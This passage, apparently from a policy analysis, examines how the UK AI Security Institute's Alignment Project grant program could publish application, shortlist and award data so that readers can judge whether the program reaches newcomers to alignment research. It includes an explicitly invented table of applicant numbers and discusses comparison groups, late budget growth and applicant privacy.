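The effect of publicity is harder to measure. A government press release and a coalition with members in several countries presumably helped the Alignment Project reach researchers who had never seen an NSF call. But UK AISI also posted its agenda on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers discuss their work. Most of the forum's readers already know the field, so some of the publicity probably brought in established researchers.

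Some applicants may also have known the AI Security Institute from its earlier grant programs. It told applicants whether people it had turned down for those programs could reuse their proposals. NSF's announcement doesn't give the number of proposals SLES received, so nobody can use it to calculate a success rate or compare the two groups of applicants.

The fairest available comparison for the Alignment Project is the AI Security Institute's own Challenge Fund, which excluded companies. The two funds differed in scope and maximum grant size, but much less than a British fund from 2025 differs from an American one from 2023. If the institute published how many companies applied to the Alignment Project and how many won grants, readers could estimate what admitting companies added.

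### Data on rejected applicants

Lists of winners can't show whether a group did badly because few of its members applied or because reviewers turned them down. For that, one needs the number of applications, shortlisted proposals and awards in each group. In this invented example, a quarter of the Alignment Project's 800 applicants are new to alignment:

| | New to alignment | Established |
|---|---|---|
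| Applied | 200 | 600 |
| Shortlisted | 15 (7.5% of applicants) | 86 (14%) |
| Funded | 9 (60% of the shortlist) | 51 (59%) |

Newcomers here win funding 4.5% of the time, compared with 8.5% for established researchers. The whole difference comes from the first stage, because newcomers who reach the shortlist and have a research sponsor to help them do as well as everyone else. A funder with these results would do better to offer help with the 500-word first-stage form than to change how it judges full proposals.

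Reviewers' scores on each criterion would help explain why newcomers were rejected. If they scored low mainly on the team's capacity to deliver, the demand for a track record was keeping them out. Low scores for relevance would suggest instead that they had misunderstood what the fund wanted, which a clearer agenda might fix. The institute could also report how many applications failed for reasons unrelated to the research, such as an ineligible host or a failed due diligence check. Entry rules cause these failures directly, and unless they are reported separately, the success rate reflects both the rules and the merit of the applications.

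The shortlist could also help show whether a grant makes people stay in alignment research. The 41 shortlisted teams that didn't win are a better comparison group than all applicants, because they passed the same first review as the winners. Winners were probably more committed from the start than the average applicant, so comparing them with everyone who applied would be misleading. If the institute checked in three years how many people in each group were still publishing on alignment, it would have a rough estimate of what the grants achieved. The estimate would be too high if the final reviewers picked the teams most likely to continue anyway.

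The late money offers a way around this. If the institute ranked the full proposals before it knew how much its new partners would give, some teams won only because the budget grew. They should closely resemble the teams just below the final cutoff, with chance explaining much of the difference between them, so comparing the two groups would give better evidence than a comparison with SLES. The result would still be imprecise, with perhaps a dozen teams in each group, and funding would not strictly follow the ranking if partners chose projects by their own criteria.

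Funders may hesitate to publish such figures because a figure for a country with only one applicant would identify that person. They could combine small countries into regions and leave out any group with fewer than five people. The figures would still exclude people who read the rules and gave up before applying. The institute's form asked about the host before the research, so if the portal kept unfinished forms, the institute could count at least the people who stopped at the host question.
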